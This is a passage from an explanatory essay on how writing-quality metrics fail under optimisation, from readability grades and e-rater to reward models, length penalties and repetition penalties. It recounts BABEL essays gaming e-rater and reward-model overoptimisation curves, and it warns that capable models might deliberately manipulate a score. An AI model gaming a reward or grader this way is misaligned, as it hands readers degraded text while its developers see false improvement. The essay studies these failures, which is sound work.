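Developers have built the formula into their systems anyway. *Keep it Simple* (2021) made it part of the score for training a simplification model. *Unsupervised Simplification of Legal Texts* (Cemri, Çukur and Koç, 2022) presented a program that swaps difficult words for easier ones and splits long sentences, and used the same formula to evaluate it. In a worked example, the program changes "plaintiff" to "spouse" in a rule that the plaintiff must have lived in the state for a year before filing for divorce. This removes one syllable from a 19-word sentence, which lowers the grade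 by 0.6. But a divorce involves two spouses, and the reader now has to infer which one the rule means. *LLM-Guided Planning and Summary-Based Scientific Text Simplification* (2025) still used the grade, along with BLEU and SARI, to compare ways of simplifying text with language models.

Automatic scores agree only weakly with readers' judgments even when nobody is gaming them. *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification* (Cardon and Doğruöz, 2025) compared 1,066 language features and eight readability formulas with people's ratings of simplified English. The strongest correlation with rated simplicity was 0.22 for single sentences and 0.30 for paragraphs, and no formula was among the ten strongest measures in either case. Those figures are probably too high, because the strongest of 1,074 correlations is likely to be partly due to chance. With 600 sentences, that many measures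 unrelated to simplicity could produce a top correlation of up to about 0.14 by luck. Correlations with how well a simplification preserved the meaning were higher, reaching 0.43. Cardon and Doğruöz conclude that the field lacks a clear definition of what it is trying to measure.

### Deliberate gaming

Adversarial failures involve someone who has different goals from the evaluator and knows, or can guess, how the score works. In an exam, for example, the student wants marks, while the examiner wants to find out how well the student writes.

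Examiners have used software to score essays for decades. Perelman recounts in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) that Ellis Page proposed in the 1960s to grade essays by features that could be counted, such as using the proportion of uncommon words to measure word choice. E-rater, a program from the Educational Testing Service, helps to mark the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. By Perelman's account, it judged vocabulary by the rarity and length of the words, and organisation and development by the number of paragraphs and their average length. Perelman compares such proxies to a wall of books in a house, which suggests that the owner is well read even though an interior decorator may have bought the books by the foot.

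In 2014 Perelman and three students built the BABEL Generator, which turns up to three keywords into a long essay of impressive-sounding nonsense. One essay that got the top mark contains the claim that "theatre constitutes both a generous atelier and a scrofulous contradiction". Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to ETS's practice site for the GRE. All got at least 4 out of 6, and 16 got a 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit. Perelman reached that length by shuffling together the paragraphs of two essays on the same keywords.

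ETS confirmed the weakness on a much larger scale. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) used BABEL to generate 106,239 nonsense essays, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them 4 or 5. The 2016 version gave some of them lower scores, but its scores were still far too high. They suggest this happens because e-rater adds up weighted features without checking whether each value is normal for real essays. The BABEL essays' vocabulary values did not overlap with those of real essays at all, so e-rater was also scoring text well outside the range it had been tested on.

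This made BABEL easy to detect. Using e-rater's own features, Cahill and colleagues trained a classifier that separated BABEL essays from real ones without error on 41,260 test essays. It flagged fewer than 100 of 434,656 other student essays, and human markers had given all but one of these the lowest mark or none. Perelman replies that the classifier solves a problem nobody has, because students can't run BABEL in an exam. But they can pad their essays and memorise rare words.

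It is less clear how much they would gain from that. In an earlier ETS experiment, described by both sides, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of e-rater's scores stayed the same. Perelman points out that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. This result doesn't really conflict with the BABEL result, since BABEL's essays are much more extreme than the ones the ETS researchers altered.

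Real exams provide some evidence too. E-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than human markers did. ETS researchers suggested this may be because students memorise long passages at coaching schools. The GRE limits the effect of inflated scores by having a person mark every essay as well. If the human score and e-rater's differ too much, a second person marks the essay and e-rater's score no longer counts.

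A language model in training can learn a coached student's tricks through trial and error, without having any goal of its own. Gao and colleagues thought their models, GPT-3 models from 2022, were too weak to manipulate a score on purpose, but warned that more capable models might. Such a model would be harder to deal with than BABEL because it could look for a new trick each time the developers blocked one.

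### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues also measured how quality changes as optimisation pressure grows. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of readers. They used its choices between pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and checked them with the large model, whose rating they called the gold score.

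The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the gold score R well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they are

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α is roughly the initial rate of improvement, and β is how quickly the improvement wears off. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n formula gives the same curve as the example about the tested range, with d in place of s. The gold score would peak at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 drafts per request. The gain would be gone at d = 4, a KL divergence of 16, but reaching that point would take about 24 million drafts. These values of α and β are only illustrative, but they show why someone who only ranks drafts may never see the gain disappear.

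Reinforcement learning can lose the whole gain much more easily than best-of-n, even though its formula puts that point further away, at e² (about 7.4) times the KL divergence at the peak, compared with four times for best-of-n. Without a penalty for distance from the original model, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, far faster than it grows with the number of drafts in best-of-n.

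Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gains lasted longer. More training comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were hardly better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It did not make the answers better at a given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

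They attribute the early gap between the proxy score and the gold score mostly to noise, and the gold score's later fall mostly to the model giving answers outside the range the proxy had learned from. If that is right, collecting fresh comparisons during training should help, because the proxy can then learn from the model's newer answers. Under simplifying assumptions, they calculate that splitting the training into k rounds, with a new proxy for each, adds βd log k to the final gold score. Retraining the proxy this way would not reduce the part of the gap that comes from noise.

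The gold score comes from a model, so the curves leave out any difference between that model and actual readers. Quality as readers judge it could start to fall earlier than the curves show.

Later work has mostly extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, although a quadratic in d did about as well. Correcting for length during training did not stop the decline and may have made it worse, perhaps because optimization shifted to other features. Smaller models, and models that had to stay closer to their starting point, relied more on length.

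*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how much overoptimisation limits the quality a developer can reach. It notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but did not find an explicit law for its effect. Such a law would help developers estimate how many more human judgements they need before they can safely train for longer.

### When raising a score is harmless

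Optimizing lightly for a style score is fairly safe even when the score is flawed. The table shows the results of applying best-of-n to the three numerical examples above, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. The average quality of a random draft is −0.25 in the last column and 0 in the other two.

| Drafts scored | Average top score, without glitches | Quality with bell-shaped errors | Quality with a glitch in 1 draft in 1,000 | Quality when it peaks at s = 2 |
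|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.30 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.54 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

Keeping the highest-scoring of 16 drafts gives much of the available improvement in all three cases. Beyond 100 drafts, which case applies matters a great deal, but it can't be identified from the score alone because the top score rises in all three.

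In the column for bell-shaped errors, quality keeps improving even under heavy pressure. But that column also assumes that the errors are unrelated to quality, which is often untrue of style scores. For example, a formula that rewards short sentences systematically underrates careful explanations that need long ones. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyzes the problem formally without assuming independence.

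Raising a score also does no harm when the feature it measures makes the text better for its reader. If the landlord's notice misspells the street where the tenant should send the form, correcting it lowers the count of spelling errors and helps the form arrive. The count can't go below zero, so the pressure to lower it ends once the errors are gone. But a model could get the same perfect score by removing the misspelt address, and the tenant would then not know where to send the form.

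## Rewarding concision

Developers have good reasons to reward short text. Padding wastes readers' time, and when Shaib and colleagues asked experts to define slop, one fault the experts named was using many words to convey little information. Every extra token also costs money and delays the answer. The simplest way to reward concision is a length penalty, which subtracts an amount from a score for each word or token of output.

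Only about 9% of users preferred short answers in the Chatbot Arena votes that Fradkin and colleagues analysed. Readers seem to dislike words that add no information, and a word count doesn't separate those from the words they need.

The lease notice had 33 words. A program that rewards brevity would score this version far higher:

> Lease ends 31 May. Renewal form due 1 May.

The shortened version has nine words, and its type–token ratio is 0.89 instead of 0.61, so two style scores improve. But it omits the instructions to sign and return the form, and the warning that the lease will not renew if the form is late. A tenant who has renewed before can probably work out what is missing, but a new tenant might return the form unsigned or assume that lateness means a small fee.

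### Three ways to save four words

A shorter text may have lost filler or content, or it may pack the same content more tightly. The second sentence of the original notice has 15 words:

> To renew the lease, sign the renewal form and return the form by 1 May.

Each of these versions has 11:

| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| To renew, sign and return the renewal form by 1 May. | Repeated words gone |
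| To renew the lease, return the renewal form by 1 May. | Signature gone |
| Lease renewal requires the signed renewal form's return by 1 May. | All the facts, packed more tightly |

A length penalty equally rewards three ways of shortening a tenant's renewal instructions. Cutting repeated words improves the sentence. If the instructions leave out the signature, the tenant could lose the flat. Packing them into "the signed renewal form's return" keeps them true and complete, but the tenant has to work out that the form must be signed and then returned.

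Lost content is fairly easy to catch, because someone can list the facts a text must contain and check for them. A packed text passes that check because the facts are still there. Most of the research on concise machine writing is about packing.

### How dense a summary should be

In *From Sparse to Dense*, Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) varied how much information a summary contained while keeping its length roughly constant. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, summarize each of 100 news articles five times. Their prompt, called Chain of Density, asked for a first summary that was long but vague, padded with phrases such as "this article discusses". For each later summary, GPT-4 added one to three entities (specific items such as people and places) that the previous one lacked, without making the summary longer or dropping any entity already there. The average number of entities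 rose from 6.4 in the first summary to 12.1 in the fifth.

Four of the paper's authors then read the summaries in shuffled order and chose a favourite for each article. GPT-4 also rated every summary from 1 to 5.

| Summary | Tokens | Entities per token | First-place votes | GPT-4's overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 0.089 | 8.3% | 4.41 |
| 2 | 67 | 0.129 | 30.8% | 4.58 |
| 3 | 67 | 0.148 | 23.0% | 4.57 |
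| 4 | 69 | 0.158 | 22.5% | 4.61 |
| 5 | 72 | 0.167 | 15.5% | 4.58 |

Random choice would give each summary 20%. The padded one did much worse than that, and the densest one also fell short. Length can hardly explain the densest one's result, since the averages differ by five tokens at most, so quality again seems to rise and then fall as the summaries get denser.

The position of the peak is much less certain. The voters agreed little, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two people) of only 0.112. Most of the second summary's lead comes from one voter, who chose it for 43 of the 100 articles. Without that voter, the second, third and fourth summaries are almost level, at about 27%, 24% and 26%. (Another voter's published percentages add up to 116, but the combined figures are consistent with 100 votes per person.) The voters had also helped to design the experiment,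 so they were not typical readers.

The paper's text says the first summary received the largest share of votes from three of the four voters, but the percentages it quotes are the table's figures for the second. The votes also don't clearly show which density readers prefer. Adams and colleagues infer a density of about 0.15 from the middle of the distribution, close to the 0.151 of human-written summaries. But the most popular single summary had a density of 0.129, which is nearer to the 0.122 that GPT-4 produced when simply asked for a very short summary.

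GPT-4's overall rating peaks at the fourth summary, two steps later than the human votes, though the last four ratings lie within 0.04 points of each other. A developer who chose the summary with the best average rating would still pick denser text than the voters most often chose. Coherence fell at every step, from 4.96 to 4.61, while informativeness rose from 4.34 to 4.74 at the fourth summary before levelling off. Averaging the two ratings hides that readers lose coherence as they gain information.

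One of the paper's examples shows the burden that denser summaries place on readers. The second summary of a story about the French broadcaster TV5Monde opens plainly, with a cyberattack hitting the network and its director confirming it. In the third, TV5Monde is "under a cyberattack confirmed by director Yves Bigot" when it loses control of its channels, and the space saved is used for the number of homes the network reaches and the name of a partner organisation. The second, less dense summary was preferred.

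### Dense constructions in recent models

GPT-4 wrote those summaries densely because its prompt required it. By 2026 readers were complaining that newer models wrote this way without being asked. The University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* explains the nickname "Claudish" for the compressed English of coding agents such as Claude Code. Yuntian Deng, a professor there, built a tool that translates Claudish for ordinary readers, and it drew over a million views on X. The views indicate interest, but they don't show how many people had trouble understanding Claudish.

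Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked for the trouble in the grammar. They counted constructions that earlier reading experiments had linked to slower or harder processing:

- object relative clauses without "that", as in "the book the professor wrote"
- nouns used as verbs, as in "calendar it"
- verbs that normally take a person or animal as subject, used with a thing, as in "this asymmetry bites"
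- three or more nouns in a stack, as in "horror movie soundtrack generator"
- long dependencies, where words that belong together grammatically stand far apart
- rare word sequences, including pairs of neighbouring words that never occur in a large reference collection.

Several of these constructions save words. "Bites" replaces "causes a problem", and "calendar it" is shorter than "put it in your calendar". If something in training rewards using fewer tokens, it could plausibly produce such constructions.

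Clark and colleagues collected text from 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier: four Claude models from Anthropic, three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models from the Llama and Olmo families, at different stages of training. Twelve models held ten chats each with a simulated user, the nine larger ones looked for bugs in five software projects, and all 14 wrote essays on seven school assignments. The researchers compared this output with human-written text, using film and television subtitles for the chats, posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange for the coding sessions, and 2,934 high-scoring student essays for the assignments.

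People's and models' writing differs in content as well as style, so the study also used round-trip translation. A program translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which roughly preserves the meaning but tends to replace unusual wording with common forms. If a construction becomes rarer after translation, the model presumably used it where an ordinary alternative was available.

For nearly all the larger models, rare word sequences were more common in the original text than in its round-trip version. The same was largely true of nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects with animate verbs, and relative clauses without "that". Relative clauses *with* "that" were less common in the originals, which suggests that the models were omitting an optional word rather than favoring relative clauses in general. The differences were mostly smaller in the essays than in chat and coding. Clark and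 colleagues speculate that long exchanges encourage compression.

Translation flattens most writing, including a good human writer's, so a drop after round-trip translation doesn't prove that the original was odd. The small models are a partial control. Text from the Llama models and the most basic Olmo model changed little, so the procedure doesn't produce large drops by itself. Within the Olmo family, the drop was larger in the model trained to follow instructions than in the basic model, and larger still in the model trained to reason, where it matched the frontier models. This is probably the study's best evidence that later training makes the writing denser, though it comes from one family.

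All nine larger models used two features more often than human writers did: rare word sequences, and things as subjects of verbs that normally describe living beings. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because the study's human figures for these features come only from the essays, which were written by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. Adult essayists might well use both features more than these pupils did.

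A bigger problem is that Clark and colleagues did not test readers' comprehension. They measured features linked to difficulty, so their counts are proxies, just as a readability grade is. The link between a construction and difficulty also varies. Most people easily read "the book the professor wrote", and Clark and colleagues note that familiar words and a clear contrast between people and things make such clauses easier.

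The same caution applies when scores improve. Claude Opus 5.5 had lower values than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the 95% intervals did not overlap. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports a second measure that also improved. The marketing agency Graphite compared articles by people and models on 9,974 matched topics, and the distance between the model's and the human writers' overall word use fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5. Graphite still found 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that the newer model used at least twice as often as people did. Improvement on two different proxies is more convincing than improvement on one, but a model can write more like people without being easier to follow.

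IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026) relays an explanation for the dense style from an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude. According to the engineer, training after Opus 4.6 concentrated on mathematics and code, and the models also practised writing technical explanations for other AI models. A language model can hold far more in working memory than a person can, so it can follow text that people find overloaded with information. The engineer thinks Opus 5.5 strikes a better balance, but does not claim that it surpasses Opus 4.6. This is one employee's view, reported second-hand, but if it is right, the models had learned to write quite well for other models rather than for people.

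### Training a model to drop words

Clark and colleagues suspect that pressure to save tokens plays a part too. They could not watch a frontier model in training, so they tried the idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. Its task was to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. The reward was

reward = c × f − λ × (number of tokens).

Here c is 1 if the sentence contains every required phrase in the right role and 0 otherwise, f is 1 if the output is a single properly formatted sentence and 0 otherwise, and λ is the length penalty, which ranged from 0 to 0.1 per token. For most events the model could choose between two correct wordings that differed by one token, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". Because the program checked for every phrase, the model benefited from shortening a sentence only if it kept all the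 required content.

Half of the 24 training runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. In those runs, every length penalty, even 0.01 per token, led the model to omit "that" in over 98% of its correct sentences, for both trained constructions where the word is optional. With no length penalty, the share of sentences without "that" ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the random seed.

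A cost of 0.01 can have such a large effect because both wordings earn full marks for correctness, which leaves length as the only difference between them. A penalty for distance from the starting model gives the longer wording some protection. In theory, such a penalty of strength β limits the change, so that the odds of the short wording are multiplied by

e^(λΔ/β),

where Δ is the number of tokens saved. The other half of the runs used β = 0.04. If the starting model used the two wordings equally often and the short one saves one token, the short one's share would settle at 56% for λ = 0.01, 68% for λ = 0.03 and 92% for λ = 0.1. The measured preference did rise more gradually in these runs.

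Leaving out "that" is good English, and people often do it, but they are more likely to keep the word when what follows is hard to predict. In "The landlord confirmed the renewal form had arrived", a reader may briefly think the landlord confirmed the form. Adding "that" prevents the misreading. A writer who always drops the word saves a token each time but makes the few sentences that need it easier to misread.

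The habit spread to similar phrases that were not in the training data, such as "sure (that)" and "so (that)", but barely any further. Clark and colleagues tested four unrelated pairs of wordings, and only one shifted. The model became more likely to choose "the old house's roof" over "the roof of the old house", but only without the distance penalty. It became no more likely to choose an active sentence over a passive one, or "to" over "in order to", and it already chose "all the cookies" over "all of the cookies" nearly every time. The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar, but not that length penalties gave frontier models their stacked nouns and odd verbs, because the small model was never tested on those.

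### Answers that stop too early

Some training methods only try to be neutral about length, and even these may encourage text that is too short. Preference training shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long texts start at a disadvantage. Several methods compensate by averaging over the n tokens:

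score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n.

In *REFA*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) argue that this length normalisation allows a shortcut in training. A model usually assigns higher probabilities to tokens later in a text. Suppose the first 10 tokens of a rejected answer have an average log-probability of −2, and the next 30 an average of −1. The whole answer scores −1.25, but its first 10 tokens alone score −2. Training is meant to lower the scores of rejected answers, and cutting them off early would do this without teaching the model why they were bad.

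The evidence for this is thin. Gupta and colleagues call the link between length and certainty a conjecture, and support it with a plot of two models' average uncertainty at different lengths. It is also unclear how the shortcut would work when the rejected answers come from a fixed dataset, since training can make those answers less likely but can't shorten them. The shortcut seems more plausible when the model writes new answers for each round of training.

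The proposed remedy penalises the model for ending an answer well short of the longest answer to the same request. Stronger penalties produced longer answers, and a moderate penalty gave the best results overall. One would expect this if the untreated model had been stopping too soon. But the results were judged by LLMs, which tend to favour long answers. One of the two win rates corrects for length, which makes the finding a bit more credible.

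### When a length penalty does little harm

The same researchers also tried the opposite, training the model to be more confident about ending its answers. As the pressure increased, the answers got shorter, and the length-corrected win rate rose and then fell. When they set budgets of 128 to 512 tokens, moderate enforcement again worked best and strict enforcement made the answers worse. A mild push towards brevity can evidently improve a model's answers, at least as scored by an LLM judge, perhaps because filler is the easiest thing to cut.

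Length penalties also seem fairly harmless in mathematics, where a program can check the result. Small models can learn to reason in far fewer words and stay about as accurate. It helps to penalize length only in correct answers, but subtracting a penalty from every reward also penalizes wrong ones. At the strongest setting in the Qwen experiment, 0.1 per token, a correct sentence of 12 tokens scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which is lower than the −0.1 for a single wrong word. Most of the sentences were presumably short enough to avoid this, since the models still managed the task. If length instead scales down the reward for a correct answer, and every wrong answer scores zero, a short wrong answer never scores higher than a correct one.

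For the lease notice, a developer could similarly list the two dates, the signature, the return of the form and the consequence of missing the deadline, then give zero to any draft that omits any of them, including the nine-word notice. Such a list is easy to write for a standard letter but much harder for an essay or an open-ended question.

Even a well-designed penalty can cause off-target drift, an unintended change in another feature. A small model trained to be brief in mathematics may start to take shortcuts on other tasks, such as checking spelling one paragraph at a time instead of word by word.

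### Readers who need the extra words

Checking for a list of required facts still doesn't catch overpacked text, and how much overpacking hurts readers depends on what they already know. The best-known evidence comes from a 1996 paper by Danielle McNamara, Eileen Kintsch and two colleagues on whether good texts are always better. They compared texts that left connections unstated with versions that spelled them out using extra headings and linking words. Readers who knew little about the subject learned more from the explicit version. Knowledgeable readers could learn more from the one with gaps, apparently because they had to work out the connections themselves. Mercado (2022), in *how less clarity could improve active processing*, concludes that writers of teaching texts might sometimes leave out a "therefore" and let students supply it.

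This offers little support for the nine-word notice. The readers who gained from the gaps already knew the subject, and they came away with a deeper understanding of it. That is worth some effort to a student, but a tenant only needs to get the form signed and sent by 1 May.

The benefit of gaps has also been inconsistent across studies. Later work with college students found it only in knowledgeable readers with weaker comprehension skills, while skilled and knowledgeable readers did better with the explicit text. *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect* (2020) tested 511 high-school students and found, in preliminary analyses, that prior knowledge mattered a great deal but that the more connected version made no difference overall. Gains for some students could have offset losses for others. Still, a developer could hardly rely on knowledgeable readers to benefit from clipped text.

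Linking words also differ in how useful they are. Teenagers tend to understand a passage better when "but" marks a contrast, and perhaps slightly better when "because" marks a cause. A phrase that only marks an addition, such as "first of all", can make the passage a little harder to follow. These effects appear mainly in difficult texts. A length penalty counts every word equally, so the model is rewarded as much for dropping a helpful "but" as for dropping a useless "furthermore".

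Replacing the word count with human ratings would not necessarily solve this. *Linguistic Features of Writing Quality* reports that highly rated student essays tended to have features associated with difficult text, and that the ratings did not correlate with any of 26 measures of how well a text links its parts. The raters were judging how well the students could write and did not need to learn anything from the essays. A score fitted to their ratings would reward difficult wording but not the links that a reader new to the subject relies on.

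## Penalising repetition

Repetition is one of the few faults in the experts' definitions of slop that a program can count, so developers often penalise it. But good writing also repeats words. The lease notice uses "form" three times because it is about one form, and a tenant who read "form", "document" and "paperwork" might wonder how many things to send back.

A detector may count any of these as repetition:

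- loops, in which a model gets stuck and writes the same words until it reaches its length limit
- stock phrases, which look harmless in one text but turn up in many
- repeated openings, where a model begins most of its answers to a request in the same way
- names, defined terms and parallel sentences, which readers often need.

### What the measures confuse

A common measure of repetition is the share of a text's n-grams that have already occurred in it. The lease notice has 30 two-word runs within its sentences, and four of them (13%) repeat an earlier one. All four repeats are useful, and no three-word run repeats. A loop repeats runs of every length, so longer n-grams separate loops from repeated terms fairly well, although refrains and legal formulas still count as repetition.

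A text's compression ratio is its original size divided by its size after compression by a program such as gzip. These programs replace a repeated stretch with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence, so text stuck in a loop gets a very high ratio, as does a table with the same words in every row. Longer texts also tend to get higher ratios because they contain more earlier text to point to. Roongta and colleagues tried this measure for SlopBench but dropped it because the models' confidence intervals overlapped.

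Both measures look at one text at a time, so neither can find an opening that a model reuses across answers. SlopBench's opener score can. If p is the share of a model's N attempts at a task that begin with the most common five words, then

opener score = 100 × (p − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N).

The formula subtracts 1/N because p is at least that large even when every attempt begins differently. A model that begins six of ten answers the same way scores about 56. The words must match exactly, so "Thanks for sending this over" and "Thank you for sending this" count as different openings.

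In 474 of the 536 combinations of model and email task, the most common opening was a greeting to the recipient named in the task, such as "hi carol thanks for reaching". Roongta and colleagues then removed greetings and headings before taking the first five words. Every model's opener score fell, by between 1.2 and 8.7 points, but the ranking of the 18 models barely changed, with eight moving one place and one moving two.

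The ranking stayed the same because the mistake raised every model's score and the real differences between models were much larger. Training on the score would be riskier, because a model could gain those few points without helping Carol, either by leaving out the greeting or by addressing her differently each time.

### How the penalties change word scores

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score before it chooses the next one. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to e^z. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives the usual rule, with a penalty θ that is typically between 1.1 and 1.3:

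new score = z / θ if z is positive

new score = z × θ if z is negative.

The score falls in both cases. Roitman describes both as pushing it towards zero, but multiplying −1.0 by 1.3 gives −1.3, which is further from zero.

The frequency and presence penalties subtract instead:

new score = z − α × (times used) − β × (1 if used, otherwise 0).

The frequency penalty α applies again with every use, while the presence penalty β applies only once.

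Suppose a model has written the lease notice as far as "If the" and is choosing the next word. The scores are invented, and θ = 1.3, α = 0.3 and β = 0.2.

| Next word | Times used | Score before | After repetition penalty | After frequency and presence penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| form | 2 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| document | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| lease | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| renewal | 1 | −1.0 | −1.3 | −1.5 |

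If these were the only candidates, the repetition penalty would lower the chance of "form" from 61% to 44%, and the other two would lower it to 43%. "Document" would become the most likely choice in both cases, and a tenant reading "If the document arrives after 1 May" may wonder whether that means the form or the lease.

When a model always takes the top-scoring token, the repetition penalty replaces a favourite with an unused runner-up if the gap between them is smaller than

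z × (1 − 1/θ),

where z is the favourite's score. Here that limit is 3.0 × 0.23 = 0.69, and the gap is 0.6. With θ = 1.1 the limit would be 0.27, and "form" would stay on top.

Dividing also makes the result depend on where zero falls on the scale. Adding 3 to every score doesn't change the model's original probabilities, but the penalty then lowers the score for "form" by 1.4 points instead of 0.7. Penalties that subtract don't have this problem.

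### Harm to data, code and names

JSON, a common format for structured data, needs a quotation mark, comma or brace around almost every item. *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (2026) reports how often a model produced valid JSON for 200 real-world schemas, which specify the fields the data must contain. Without a penalty, 97% of the outputs were valid. With θ = 1.1, the low end of the usual range and the default in Ollama (a program for running models on one's own computer), 95.5% were valid. With θ = 1.3, the high end of the range, 23% were valid.

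The same work tested the penalty on program code, using the model StarCoder2-7B and 164 programming problems. At 48,919 places, the model's most likely token had already appeared and its second most likely had not. The penalty changed the choice at 27,720 of these places (57%), and the gap rule above predicted the changes almost perfectly. The 57% combines results for penalties from 1.1 to 1.5, so a mild penalty would change a smaller share. *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation* (2025) also warns that code constantly needs tokens such as "=", "(" and "[", and it proposes a penalty based on the programming language's grammar instead.

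Developers can protect the punctuation with constrained decoding, which Roitman recommends whenever a program will read the output. At each step, the software blocks every token that would break the required format. If the format allows only a closing brace, a repetition penalty can't prevent the model from producing it. But JSON allows almost any text inside a name field, so the penalty could still alter a customer's name when it appears again.

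Neither study measured ordinary prose, but a repetition penalty works the same way on names and defined terms. A contract that calls someone "the Tenant" in one clause and "the Occupier" in the next to avoid repetition may raise an unintended legal question.

A writer can also avoid repeating nouns by using pronouns. The lease notice could end like this:

> If it arrives after that date, it will not renew.

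The first "it" refers to the form and the second to the lease. Only one of the notice's 28 two-word runs is now a repeat, down from four of 30, and its type–token ratio rises from 0.61 to 0.74. Both scores improve, but the tenant has to work out that the two pronouns refer to different things. Most tenants would manage that in a three-sentence notice, but some might not in a letter that also discussed a deposit and a second form.

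### Penalising only loops

The usual penalties don't even reliably stop loops. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) explains that the repetition penalty is the same whether a token has appeared once or 500 times, so a strong loop can continue. The frequency penalty grows with each use, but it does so for every common word. At α = 0.3, a word that the model has used 40 times loses 12 points, which cuts its odds against an unused word by a factor of about 160,000. If a model reasons for thousands of tokens before answering, it soon can't write "the". It may repeat one token until the penalty rules it out, and then do the same with another.

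Their alternative, the LZ penalty, borrows from LZ77, the compression method behind gzip. For each candidate token, a program estimates how many bits the compressor would need if that token came next. It multiplies this number by a small constant and adds the result to the token's score, so tokens that would make the text more compressible fall behind. Leaving out terms that are the same for every candidate, the number of bits is

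log₂ V for a token that does not occur in the recent text

log₂ δ for a token that occurred δ tokens ago

log₂(1 + (d − l − 1) / (l × d)) − 1 for a token that continues a run of l tokens copied from d tokens back.

V is the size of the vocabulary. With 128,000 tokens and the constant of 0.15 that they chose, the rule works out as follows:

| Candidate token | Bits | Added to its score |
|---|---|---|
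| Not in the last 512 tokens | 17.0 | 2.55 |
| Used 100 tokens ago, continues nothing | 6.6 | 1.00 |
| Continues a one-token match from 100 tokens back | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Continues a ten-token run from 100 tokens back | −0.9 | −0.13 |

A repeated token falls at most about 2.7 points behind an unused one, however often it recurs, so common words stay available. The penalty also lapses once the earlier use is far enough back. Ginart and colleagues say that the penalty increases quickly with the length of the match, but in their formula nearly all of that increase comes with the first matching token. The second word of an ordinary phrase such as "renewal form" is therefore penalised almost as heavily as the eleventh word of a loop.

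The LZ penalty was tested on two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-14B, using graduate-level science questions and problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The tests covered a range of temperatures, a setting for how randomly a model chooses its words. The LZ penalty left practically no loops, without a noticeable loss of accuracy. The best repetition penalty still left loops in up to about 4% of answers at low temperatures. The strongest frequency penalties cut QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME to about zero and caused loops, which appeared in more than half of its answers at most temperatures.

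These tests checked only the final answers, so they don't show whether the LZ penalty affects names or terminology in prose. The constant also had to be chosen carefully, since 0.1 was sometimes too weak and 0.2 sometimes too strong. Ginart and colleagues concede that the penalty might spoil deliberate repetition, such as writing the letter "a" 100 times on request.

### Removing stock phrases

A penalty that looks at one text can't find a phrase that a model uses once in every story. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, had each model write 2,000 pieces from creative-writing prompts and compared its wording with human text:

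overuse ratio = frequency in the model's text / frequency in human text.

They calculated this for single words and for runs of two and three words, after dropping function words such as "a" and "the". In stories by Google's gemma-3-12b, "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as common as in human writing, and the name Elara 85,513 times. The most extreme ratios are partly due to rarity in human text, since even a few uses of a name that people hardly ever write produce a huge ratio. But the models do repeat certain words and phrases. A Mistral model produced "voice barely whisper" 62 times in response to 96 prompts, and "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 98.5% of the 67 models they compared.

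A phrase had to appear in responses to at least three prompts to make the list of overused phrases, so that the name of one story's hero wouldn't be included. The human text used for comparison also has to be the same kind as the text being scored. If a housing office's letters were compared with fiction, they would seem to overuse "renewal form" enormously.

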